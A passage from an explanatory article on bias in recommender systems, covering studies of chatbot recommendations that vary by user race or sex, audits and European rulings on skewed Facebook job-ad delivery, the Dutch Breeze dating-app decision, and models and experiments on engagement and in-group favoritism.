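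People looking for work are unlikely to state their sex, but other words can reveal it. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) used the histories of 300 users of a job site and 300 readers of a news site, and replaced "this user" in the request with a pronoun or a role such as "a senior citizen". Pronouns generally changed the recommendations less than roles did, and roles left almost none of the recommended news titles unchanged.

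Quality changed much less than the lists did. The researchers scored quality from 0 to 1 by how closely the suggestions resembled items they had held back from the same person's record. Describing the user lowered the score by an average of 0.02 for jobs and 0.01 for news. One of the larger drops was in Mistral 7B's score, which fell from 0.58 to 0.46 when they described news readers as parents of young children. They gave every role to every user, true or not, so this drop may show only that false information makes recommendations worse.

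A list can therefore change without getting worse. Perfect overlap between lists also doesn't mean a system is fair, because a model that recommended the same ten blockbusters to everyone would achieve it and still serve many people badly.

### Personalization or stereotyping?

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied this question with choices that matter more than films. They sent seven chatbots about 120,000 artificial requests to recommend universities or neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, some hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group, and the rest gave no sign of it. The researchers then used US government data to find what share of each university's students or neighborhood's residents belonged to the user's race.

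Stating a race other than White changed this share strongly. Associations had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect alone had little or no effect. The researchers also asked the chatbots whether race had influenced their suggestions. When GPT-4o said yes to Black users, the neighborhoods it had suggested averaged 35.6% Black. When it acknowledged no influence, they averaged 15.9%, still above the 12.5% for requests that gave no sign of race.

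Some of these differences may be welcome. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" may well want to hear about historically Black universities, but one who mentions volunteering for an organization that serves Black neighborhoods has not asked for recommendations based on race and may not be Black. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a chatbot should use someone's identity only when that person wants it to, and should always disclose when it does.

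Ignoring identity altogether can also disadvantage some users. When requests gave no sign of race, the suggestions closely resembled those for White users, so other users had to reveal more about themselves to get results that fit them equally well. But a chatbot that recommends neighborhoods based on race could help continue a pattern from the history of American housing, in which members of racial minorities could not get homes or services outside certain areas. This could happen even if each person finds the suggestions reasonable.

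Personalization can also be too narrow when the user has invited it. The neighborhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested to people who said they were Black contained 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's contained more than half. The chatbots' reasons were sometimes cruder than their recommendations. Among students with similar test scores and the same worries about cost, a change of dialect alone led the chatbots to stress part-time work to Black students and lenient admissions to Hispanic students.

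This last case is stereotyping, because a guess about the group replaced what the student had said. A rough test for other cases is whether the attribute adds something the user wants considered or stands in for facts already in the request or history. A person's sex should add little to a list of 20 favorite films, but their religion may be very relevant to their choice of neighborhood. Telling a model to avoid bias doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Rotar and colleagues told models not to be biased with regard to "her", the models recommended more news about women.

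All of these tests used small models or models their makers have since replaced, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens with today's chatbots.

### Do offline scores measure benefit?

Most evidence of gaps between user groups comes from offline tests. The main objection is that these tests measure agreement with past behavior instead of benefit to the user. A list of films that someone would have watched anyway can get a perfect score without helping them.

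The error may also be larger for some groups than for others, which would distort comparisons between them. Suppose two listeners each get ten recommended songs and would love five of them. One mostly plays chart music and has already played four of the five. The other likes obscure music and has played only one. An offline test can count only songs in the listeners' records, so it finds four hits for the first listener and one for the second. Yet both lists are equally good, and the second listener arguably gains more, with four discoveries instead of one.

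The error can also make a badly served group look well served. Neophytou and colleagues cite research on search engines finding that the least satisfied users can have the highest measured scores, because they come back only for easy searches. Something similar may have happened on Last.fm, where the least active listeners scored higher than slightly more active ones. They may have used the service only to find very mainstream music, or much of their listening may have been to favorite artists they had entered when they signed up. People who gave up on a service may not appear in the data, and the researchers also removed the tenth of listeners who had played 40 artists or fewer.

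Offline tests can still show which group gets worse recommendations if their scores are equally wrong for each group. For example, if a test misses half of everyone's benefit, the worse-served group will still score lower. But the errors may differ when one group's favorite items are better known than another's, as the example of the two listeners shows. Assuming equal errors is therefore safer when comparing men and women with similar tastes than when comparing fans of chart music with fans of obscure music.

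Researchers can also ask users to rate their recommendations. Wang and Chen (2021), in *User Bias in Beyond-Accuracy Measurement of Recommendation Algorithms*, used a survey in which more than 11,000 users of a commercial platform rated recommendations for relevance, diversity, novelty, unexpectedness and serendipity. They compared four algorithms by users' sex, age and personality. Because some people give higher ratings than others for the same experience, Wang and Chen also examined whether some groups tended to rate more generously.

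The most direct test would be a field experiment that reported its results by group. Platforms already run experiments on millions of people, as Netflix did in 2025, so the extra work would mostly be analysis. They would also need to know each user's group, but a fifth of the Last.fm listeners, for example, had not given their age.

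## Who is shown jobs, homes, courses and partners?

Unequal access to options is harder for the person affected to notice and correct than a poor list of recommendations. A listener can tell that a playlist is bad and look for other music, but a woman whose feed never includes a vacancy for a mechanic can't apply for it and has no reason to suspect that other people saw it.

This also makes the problem hard to prove, because no user can see what everyone else sees. Advertising gives outsiders a way to check, because anyone can buy an ad on Facebook, and the platform then reports some facts about the people who saw it. An advertising system is a recommender that predicts how each person will respond to each ad and combines this with what the advertiser will pay.

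### How a neutral ad can reach mostly men

An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad (targeting), and the platform chooses which of those people see it (delivery). Meta does not let advertisers target job ads by sex in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories, according to Dotto, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025). This rule does not apply to delivery.

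Facebook delivers ads through an auction. Whenever there is room for an ad on someone's screen, all the ads targeting that person compete for it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's published rule for comparing them:

*total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score*

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The quality score rates the ad's image and text. Advertisers usually set only a budget and let Meta choose the bid for each user, so Meta's software controls all three numbers.

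Suppose a garage targets an ad for a mechanic's job at equal numbers of men and women. The garage bids €1 per click, and the ad's quality score is 0.01. The system predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click, so the ad's total value is 0.04 for a man and 0.03 for a woman. If the strongest competing ad is equally likely to have any total value between 0 and 0.05, the garage wins 80% of the auctions for men and 60% of those for women, so 57% of its impressions go to men.

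Competition can skew the audience even if the system expects men and women to respond equally. Suppose cosmetics firms bid more for women, so that the strongest competing ad for a woman has a value of up to 0.08. If the predicted click rate is 3% for everyone, the garage still wins 80% of the auctions for men but only 50% of those for women.

| | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Impressions going to men |
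|---|---|---|---|
| Same predictions, same competition | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Lower predicted response from women | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Higher competing bids for women | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Both | 80% | 37.5% | 68% |

In the third row, nobody has assumed anything about women and car repair. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann point out in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) that advertisers with larger budgets for some racial groups can skew delivery by race in the same way.

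A small budget can make the skew much larger, because the system can spend all of it on the people it predicts are most likely to click. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women are eligible to see an ad, and 450 of the men and 50 of the women often look at posts about car repair. If the budget covers 500 people and the system picks exactly those 500, the audience is 90% male. Men are nine times as likely as women to see the ad (4.5% versus 0.5%), although more than 95% of men don't see it either.

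The system bases its predictions on past behavior, including that of similar users. A woman who has never seen a mechanic's vacancy may get a low score because other women ignored such ads. "It predicts that the past will repeat", the researcher Piotr Sapiezynski says in AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*. If the ad then goes mostly to men, most of the new clicks come from men too, and the feedback loop described earlier begins.

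### Testing delivery with pairs of ads

An ad may reach mostly men for reasons unrelated to how the platform treats its content. More men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have outbid the ad's buyer to reach women. To rule out these explanations, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran ads in pairs in 2019, with the same targeting and at the same time. If both ads reach an audience that is 60% male, the cause is something that affects them both. If one audience is 60% male and the other 40%, the difference must come from how the platform handled the two ads.

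As Brody (2025) recounts in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, ads for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers one that was 75% Black. Early audits also found skewed delivery of housing ads and supported legal action in the United States, where Meta has since agreed to adjust how it delivers housing ads and has extended the adjustment to job and credit ads.

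Lumber work and cashier work require different skills, so the system may have shown each ad to the people who were qualified. To control for this, researchers at the University of Southern California in 2021 paired ads for jobs with identical qualifications at employers whose workforces differed by sex. For example, two delivery firms might both require only a driving license, while one employs mostly men and the other mostly women. If the first firm's ad reaches more men than the second firm's, qualifications can't be the reason.

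When the researchers ran the same job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn, they found a statistically significant skew by sex in Facebook's delivery but not in LinkedIn's. The non-significant result doesn't prove that LinkedIn had no skew, but it is evidence that a platform can deliver job ads with less skew than Facebook did.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann applied this approach to race and higher education in their 2024 audit. In the US, Black students make up 25% of students at for-profit colleges but 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges, where 29% to 79% of students were Black, with three public universities, where 2% to 7% were. All six offered part-time degrees online, so it mattered less where the people seeing the ads lived. They also avoided very selective colleges so that differences in people's qualifications would matter less.

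Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. The researchers used voter records that include race to build audiences in which all the White people came from one set of regions and all the Black people from another. If every Black person in an audience lives around Raleigh and every White person around Charlotte, an impression in Raleigh must have gone to a Black user. People in the two places may use Facebook differently, but this affects both ads in a pair.

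Imana and colleagues found that Meta showed the for-profit colleges' ads to relatively more Black users, with a statistically significant difference in two of the three pairs. These ads had neutral images and text, and the skew grew when the researchers used the kind of ads the colleges really run. They also tested three colleges whose enrollment or marketing practices had drawn legal scrutiny, and Meta again showed their ads to relatively more Black users than it did the ads for public universities.

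In this case, seeing more ads may itself be the harm. Graduates of for-profit colleges can do poorly financially, and a person who sees only ads for these colleges may not learn that a public university offers a similar online degree. Counting how many education ads each group sees would not reveal this harm.

The audits show that the platform's choices cause a skew, but not exactly how. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that people may know one college's name better than another's, or have relatives who attended one of them. Outsiders also can't tell whether the system relies on what each person has done or on what similar people have done.

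Paired ads can also miss some unequal access. In the third row of the table above, women see the garage's ad less often because other advertisers outbid it. Any other job ad with the same bid and predicted response would lose those auctions too, so a paired test would show no difference between the two ads, even though women would see fewer vacancies than men.

Unequal access can also arise without an auction. The language models discussed earlier suggested different job openings and neighborhoods depending on how the request described the user.

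### The European rulings on Facebook's job ads

The European cases began with tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which paid to run real vacancies from the job site Indeed as Facebook ads, using gender-neutral images and wording. Global Witness reported that in an early UK test, 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. In its later tests in six countries, including France and the Netherlands, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

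These tests compared different occupations, so some of the skew may reflect who was qualified or interested. That makes the tests weaker evidence than the 2021 audit, though they were strong enough that Meta had to explain itself.

European law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, as when a firm refuses to hire people with a certain skin color. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice particularly disadvantages people who share such an attribute. The discrimination doesn't have to be deliberate, and the practice is lawful if it has an objective justification. In the United States, the similar doctrine of disparate impact is also based on outcomes, whatever their cause.

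On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains that showing job ads is a service, so the rules on equal treatment in services apply. Global Witness's research created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to rebut but didn't. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it.

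Assigning the burden of proof this way matters because outsiders can measure the audience but can't inspect the algorithm. Meta acknowledged that the algorithm can use a user's sex as an input and, according to the Institute, did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. The complainants had also alleged age discrimination, but the Institute did not find any.

On October 10, 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, also found that Facebook's system treats users differently because of their sex, which is indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* quotes a Meta spokesperson's reply, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

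The Dutch ruling isn't legally binding, but a court would have to consider it if the dispute went further. Meta declined to comment on the ruling, and had argued during the case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The complainants had also gone to the data protection authorities in both countries. A Dutch lawyer told Dotto that the ruling could lead the Dutch authority to impose fines or order changes to the algorithm.

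By October 2026, the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, one of the Dutch complainants, valued the ruling mainly as a precedent. In an interview in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, the group's lawyer Berty Bannor said it was the first time an equality body had confirmed that a big technology company has such a duty of care. Bannor also warned that using location can lead to indirect discrimination. If poorer people live in certain neighborhoods, a system that uses location may show them mostly ads for manual jobs without using income data.

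In the United States, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, has sued Meta, making the same allegation about college ads as the 2024 audit. Meta argued that the group had no valid claim and that the company was immune under Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from some liability for other people's content. A court in Washington, D.C., rejected both arguments in July 2025. According to Brody, who formerly led the legal team behind the case, the court held that the alleged conduct would be both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. The decision let the case proceed but did not establish that the allegations are true.

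### What could justify a skewed audience?

Under EU law, a practice that puts one sex at a disadvantage is justified if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Helping an employer fill a vacancy without wasting money is surely a legitimate aim. If a job requires a nursing qualification, showing the ad only to qualified nurses would be a sensible way to pursue that aim, even if most of them are women.

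Facebook's auction has a weaker connection to that aim because the estimated action rate predicts whether someone will click, not whether they can do the job. A man who likes videos of sports cars may click on the garage's ad out of curiosity, while a trained mechanic who rarely uses Facebook gets a low score. If the system knows that a particular woman has worked in a garage, the clicking habits of other women should add little. The comparison with LinkedIn also matters, because Facebook's method is hard to call necessary if another platform can deliver similar ads with less skew.

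According to Brody, Meta argues that people get the ads most relevant to them and that any discrepancies even out at scale. The relevance argument is serious, because if fewer women want to be mechanics, showing the ad equally to both sexes would cost the garage more per applicant and give many women an ad they don't care about. But relevance can't justify a skew larger than the real difference in interest, and past clicks are a poor measure of interest in jobs that women have rarely been shown.

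The claim that discrepancies even out is less convincing. A woman who sees an ad for a nursery job instead of a mechanic's job has seen as many job ads as a man, but she has different options, possibly with different pay. Brody compares her to a Black railway passenger under segregation. In 1950, the US Supreme Court held that "it is no answer to the particular passenger who is denied service" that the railway serves people like him on average.

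The comparison is imperfect because the passenger had asked for a seat, whereas nobody asks Facebook for a particular ad, and a woman who is looking for work can still find the vacancy on Indeed. Skewed ad delivery probably does the most harm to people who aren't searching but would have changed jobs if they had seen the right one.

### When the options are people

On a dating app, the recommended items are other users. Breeze, a Dutch app with about 30,000 active users a month, shows each person only a handful of profiles a day and arranges a date at a bar or restaurant if two people like each other. Its users depend much more on the algorithm's choices than people on many other apps, who can keep rejecting suggestions until they find someone they like.

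Some users of the Dutch dating app Breeze told the company that they weren't seeing enough ethnic diversity. The company checked the app, concluded that it was probably showing dark-skinned users less often, and asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights what the law allowed the company to do. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025), by de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, discusses the case.

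Breeze's algorithm had no data on ethnicity and could not use people's photos. It used the text of their profiles and records of who had liked whom, and it favored people with a high chance of matching. Breeze assumed that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity, and most of its users were light-skinned.

Those two facts are enough to put a minority at a disadvantage, even if no group is pickier than another. Suppose 80% of users are light-skinned and 20% dark-skinned, and everyone likes 40% of the profiles from their own group and 20% of those from the other. If everyone saw every profile, a light-skinned person would get likes from 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36% of users, and a dark-skinned person from 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%. An algorithm that favors profiles with more likes would then show dark-skinned users' profiles less often.

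Dating app users whose profiles are shown to fewer people also have fewer options themselves. A match requires both people to like each other, so a dark-skinned woman can't match with a man she likes unless the app shows him her profile.

In its 2023 decision, the Institute reasoned that users are free to prefer partners of a certain ethnicity, but a company may not discriminate when it provides access to a service. It interpreted access broadly, so an app that works sufficiently worse for dark-skinned users gives them less access even if they can all sign up. The Institute ruled out direct discrimination because the algorithm had no information on ethnicity, but it found that the effect was indirect discrimination.

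Breeze had asked whether it could change the algorithm. The Institute answered that Breeze had to, since it had offered no objective justification. Breeze had also asked whether raising dark-skinned users' chances of a match would count as positive discrimination, meaning special treatment for a disadvantaged group. The Institute decided it would not, because the change would give those users a more equal position rather than a privileged one.

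However, the Institute accepted Breeze's own account of the skew without citing research to support it. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite studies from the United States and Europe in which people looking for partners online tended to prefer their own ethnicity. These studies make the skew likely, but they don't show how large it was on Breeze. The company would have trouble measuring it because it doesn't ask users for their ethnicity.

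## How do recommenders learn biases that users would reject on reflection?

Facebook's ad auction and Instagram's Explore page both rank items by what people are likely to do next, such as click, like or keep watching. This works well for users if their choices reflect what they want, which economists call the revealed-preference assumption.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips to illustrate the problem. A party guest eats nearly all the chips, and the host must decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A host who considers only how fast the bowl empties will keep refilling it.

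If people click on things they don't want as often as they skip things they would have liked, the errors cancel out over thousands of clicks, and a recommender can still learn what they want. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, define the error as the gap between what a person chooses and what they would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time. They argue that traditional recommenders are built on the assumption that this error averages zero among similar people facing similar choices.

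But people often err in the same direction. If viewers typically plan to watch one episode and end up watching three, the average error is two episodes, and more data will only strengthen the system's inference that they want three. The usual accuracy tests won't reveal the problem, because the system correctly predicts that people will watch the third episode. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, warn that machine learning "inadvertently hides its own failures" in this way.

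### How more viewing can leave a user worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model the user as two selves. A deliberate self decides whether to open the app, based on what the whole visit is likely to be worth. An automatic self reacts to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The deliberate self can end the visit only when an item doesn't appeal to the automatic self.

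The outcome depends on four numbers:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self.
- *W* is the value of what the person could otherwise do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the automatic self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

On average, the deliberate self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. The automatic self then keeps the person there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which wastes time worth *W*. This gives two formulas:

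*expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

*expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

Suppose someone wants to watch five short videos (*q* = 0.8). Each video is worth 3 to them, and doing something else in the same time is worth 1.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the person stops visiting) | 0 |

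The longest visit this person will accept is 15 videos, when *p* is about 0.91 and the visit is worth nothing to them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only moreishness, the content that maximizes viewing leaves the user with no benefit. If the platform makes its content any more moreish, the person stops using it, so engagement would rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

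Better videos can also increase viewing. If the videos were good enough that the person wanted nine instead of five, and the videos had no pull on the automatic self, the benefit would be 18. The platform would record an average of nine videos per visit in either case, and could not tell from that average whether the user had gained 18 or 6.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make users happy and measures their happiness by viewing time, so the harm would arise even without a profit motive or any intent to exploit users.

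Some moreishness can be good for users. If the more moreish videos were also more enjoyable, so that their value rose from 3 toward 4 as *p* rose toward 1, the person in the example would be best off with *p* at about 0.55. A platform that maximized viewing would raise *p* to about 0.94, where the benefit is again zero. Engagement is a reasonable guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If the content varies in value, engagement can mislead even when the automatic self plays no part, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

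The model matters for fairness because people differ in how strongly the same feed appeals to their automatic selves. Suppose two people both want five videos, but *p* is 0.5 for one and 0.9 for the other. The second person watches 14 videos to the first person's 6 and gets a ninth of the benefit. The second person also supplies more than twice as much viewing data, and so has more influence on what the system learns despite benefiting less from the feed.

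Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some were happier. These results are consistent with the model, but nobody has used the model to measure moreishness on a real platform. The model also assumes that people correctly foresee how much a visit will be worth. Someone who always expects to watch only five videos but watches more could keep visiting even if the visits leave them worse off, so the model may be too optimistic.

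### Adding prejudice to the model

People tend to favor members of their own group, and psychologists have found that this tendency is often stronger in snap decisions than in considered ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that a recommender trained on snap decisions will therefore be more biased than its users want.

In their model, *u* is how much the user values an item on reflection, and *b* is the strength of the bias against items from other groups (the out-group):

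*chance of a click on own-group content = logistic(u)*

*chance of a click on out-group content = logistic(u × (1 − b))*

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), turns any number into a probability. The bias may also be present in slow choices, but it is larger in fast ones.

Suppose a user values an own-group post and an out-group post equally, with *u* = 1. The user has a 73% chance of clicking the own-group post. For the out-group post, the chance is 71% if the user chooses slowly and *b* is 0.1, but 65% if the user chooses fast and *b* is 0.4. In the fast case, a system that ranks by clicks would rank the out-group post as if it were an own-group post worth only 0.6 to the user.

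The formula penalizes out-group posts only when *u* is positive. If *u* is −1 and *b* is 0.4, the chance of a click is 27% for the own-group post and 35% for the out-group post, because shrinking a negative number brings it closer to zero. This case is common, since *u* is negative for anything with less than a 50% chance of a click. In the researchers' first experiment, people chose about 18% of the films they saw, which corresponds to a *u* of about −1.5. Subtracting the bias, as in logistic(*u* − *b*), would penalize out-group posts whatever the value of *u*, so the formula needs fixing, but the idea behind it still holds.

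Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that recommenders favor fast reactions because these are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, but presents no new data on this. If the argument is right, the biases a recommender learns depend heavily on which actions the platform records. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults, who reported giving some actions on social media, streaming and shopping sites much more thought than others. TikTok's ranking formula, as the *New York Times* described it, combined predicted likes, comments and viewing time, apparently without adjusting for how much less thought it takes to let a video play than to write a comment.

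### Choosing films in a hurry

Agan and colleagues tested whether haste matters by asking 981 Americans to pick four films from a list of 42, with the promise of a link to watch one. The films appeared three at a time, each with a stranger's recommendation, such as "Amanda A. recommends". The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned names that suggested the recommender's race and sex, so the films themselves could not explain a preference for some names. Recommenders counted as own-group if they shared the participant's race or sex.

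About half of the participants were told they had only five minutes and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others were told they had 15 minutes, which was plenty. In practice, the difference was modest. Rushed participants averaged 3.8 minutes and the others 5.7.

Participants were more likely to choose a film when the recommender belonged to their own group, by 1.4 percentage points if they were unhurried and 3.1 points if they were rushed. The paper's regression results differ slightly, at 0.9 and 3.0 points. By those figures, rushing added 2.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the effect of rushing is probably real but could be very small.

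The researchers then trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. To predict what people would pick, both models used ten facts, including the film's rating and the race and sex of the participant and the recommender. Commercial systems might not use race directly, but they can often infer it from other data. When the two models ranked films for the same new people, the one trained on rushed choices put own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than out-group ones, compared with about 1 place higher for the one trained on unhurried choices.

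### Bias in the ranking but not in the choices

A second experiment used only white men, 753 in total, which made it simpler to define their own group. They favored own-group recommendations by 0.8 points when unhurried and 0.5 points when rushed. Neither figure was statistically significant, though the experiment was too small to rule out favoritism of 2 points. Yet the models trained on these choices favored own-group recommendations by 1.9 and 3.3 places, respectively, and both were significant.

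One reason is that ranking can turn a small difference in clicks into a large difference in position. For example, a model might rank 20 films with own-group names and 20 with out-group names, and predict that people will pick 14% of the first set and 13% of the second. If it has no other information about the films, it will put all 20 own-group films first, and the average positions of the two sets will differ by 20 places. Information such as genre would mix the two sets and reduce the gap.

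Predictions are also less noisy than choices. A person may pick a film because of its poster, and such accidents make a small bias hard to detect. A model averages over them by giving similar films similar scores. Agan and colleagues illustrate this with simulated clicks that slightly favor the user's own group. With samples of 500, the average p-value was 0.122 for the clicks and 0.015 for the predictions, which means the gap was harder to attribute to chance in the predictions.

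However, a significant gap in the predictions doesn't prove that people were biased. If participants picked slightly more own-group films by chance, the model would score all such films slightly higher, and a test on those scores could find a clear difference. Haste is also unlikely to explain the second experiment's results, because the rushed choices showed slightly less favoritism than the unhurried ones, while the ranking trained on the rushed choices showed more.

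A skewed ranking still affects people, whatever caused it. In a third experiment, 757 white men chose films in a hurry. Some saw the films in random order, and others saw them ranked by the model trained on the second experiment's rushed choices. This model placed own-group recommendations 8.3 places higher, about the same boost it gave films in a person's favorite genre.

Own-group favoritism was less than one point and not significant with the random order, but about four points with the model's order. Position bias probably explains much of the increase, since people tend to pick what they see first, and these participants had also heard that the order reflected what they would like most. If another model were trained on these choices, its training data would contain a clear own-group bias, although the researchers had detected none in the original choices.

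### Comparing two systems on Facebook

Agan and colleagues also audited two of Facebook's systems in 2020. News Feed ranks posts, many of them from a user's friends, while People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 Facebook users, people reported putting more thought into adding friends than into reacting to posts, so the theory predicts more bias in News Feed.

In the US, 662 people shared their screens with an interviewer over Zoom. They rated posts among the first 60 in their feed from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while the interviewer noted what race each poster appeared to be. Of these participants, 436 also rated how familiar they were with each of the first 60 suggestions in People You May Know.

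News Feed ranked posts from people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than other posts the user wanted to see just as much. A post ranked 1.69 places higher for each standard deviation increase in how much the user wanted to see it. Posts from people of the user's own race were also 2.2 percentage points more likely to be in the first ten, where about 18% of posts appeared. The gap remained when the researchers excluded posts by family members. In People You May Know, they found no favoritism toward the user's own race, and their margin of error ruled out an advantage of more than 0.19 places.

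They repeated the audit with about 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed put posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The difference in People You May Know was only about a fifth of a place, but this smaller study could not rule out a difference of up to 0.84 places, not far below the News Feed figure.

A gap of about one place in 60 is small for any single post, but it recurs whenever the user opens the feed, and it affects friends the user has already chosen to add. Agan and colleagues cite research that links contact with people outside one's close circle to better job prospects and higher income, so a feed that hides such people may also reduce a user's access to options.

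### Is haste the cause?

The audits show different results for two systems, but not why. News Feed ranks posts by people the user already knows, while People You May Know ranks possible new contacts, and the two presumably use different data. For example, News Feed may favor friends with whom the user often exchanges comments. If those friends are mostly of the user's own race, the feed will favor that race even if the user thought carefully about every comment. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of automatic choices, and that they cannot know exactly how Facebook's algorithms work.

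The audits also adjusted for different things: how much someone wants to see a post and how familiar they are with a suggested friend, only the first of which is a preference. That mismatch probably doesn't explain the US result, because even without adjustment, the average positions of own-group and out-group suggestions differed by less than 0.1 places.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers could compare only the order of the first 60 suggestions, about 59% of which were people of the user's own race. People You May Know may have already passed over suitable people of other races when it gathered candidates, and the researchers could not have detected that bias from the order of those 60.

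The evidence that haste itself increases bias comes mainly from the first film experiment, and the second did not replicate it. In an essay summarized on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a writer known as Literal Banana argues that research on automatic behavior is unsound. The blog itself calls a famous part of that research debunked, namely John Bargh's studies of social priming, which reported that subtle cues change people's behavior without their noticing. Agan and colleagues need only the more modest claim that people choose differently in a hurry, which their film experiments tested directly.

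Larger experiments could settle whether haste has this effect on film choices. Agan (2025) registered two follow-ups, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, each with 1,600 white men choosing five films. Rushed participants get five minutes in one experiment and one minute in the other. Agan first registered a single experiment on July 11, 2025, without specifying how long rushed participants would have. The researchers added both time limits in an update a week later, explaining that they did not know how fast people must choose before they feel stressed or act automatically.

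The registry listed no results as of March 2026. Each experiment can reliably detect an effect of 2.1 percentage points, the same size as the first experiment's estimate. If they detect no effect, haste could still have an effect smaller than 2.1 points.

### Are stated preferences any better?

The News Feed audit treats people's ratings as a measure of what they really want, but participants may not have answered candidly. Few people would want to tell an interviewer that they prefer posts by friends of their own race. On average, participants rated own-group and out-group posts almost equally, which could mean either that they had no racial preference or that they hid one.

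Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race. When they asked 50 participants what it was about, none mentioned race or bias. A participant deliberately hiding a preference would also have had to keep track of their ratings for each group over dozens of posts. These are good reasons to doubt deliberate concealment, but participants might still rate friends' dull posts generously out of habit, and do so more often for some friends than for others.

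Their other reply is less convincing. They argue that politeness should also have distorted the People You May Know results, yet they found no bias there. But participants rated only how familiar those people were, and there is little reason to be polite about that.

The researchers also compared ratings with behavior. Own-group posts made up 45% of the posts that people most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten in their feeds and 60% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. These percentages do not seem to cover the same kinds of posts, so the apparent bias added by the feed and by the users may not be real. Own-group posts also made up 60% of all the posts by individuals that the researchers recorded, so the share among recent reactions may not show any favoritism.

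Asking people what they want therefore doesn't show what they would want on reflection. Ludwig and colleagues call the choice a person would make after careful thought a "reflective equilibrium", adapting a term from the philosopher John Rawls. They suggest testing for it by giving a small random sample of users more information and other suggestions. People who have already reached their considered choice should be less likely to change it. On Facebook, researchers could show some users how their feed ranks friends of different races and let them change the order.

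Some users might still prefer posts from their own group after thinking it over. Agan and colleagues' model allows for this, since the bias in slow choices can be above zero. A feed that followed these users' considered preferences exactly would still rank posts from their friends in other groups lower.

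## How can rankings and page designs exploit cognitive biases?

A recommender trained on hasty clicks can learn its users' biases without anyone intending it. A site can also exploit biases directly through how it presents recommendations, because people judge an item partly by the star rating beside it, the other items on the page and its position in the list.

### Displayed ratings as anchors

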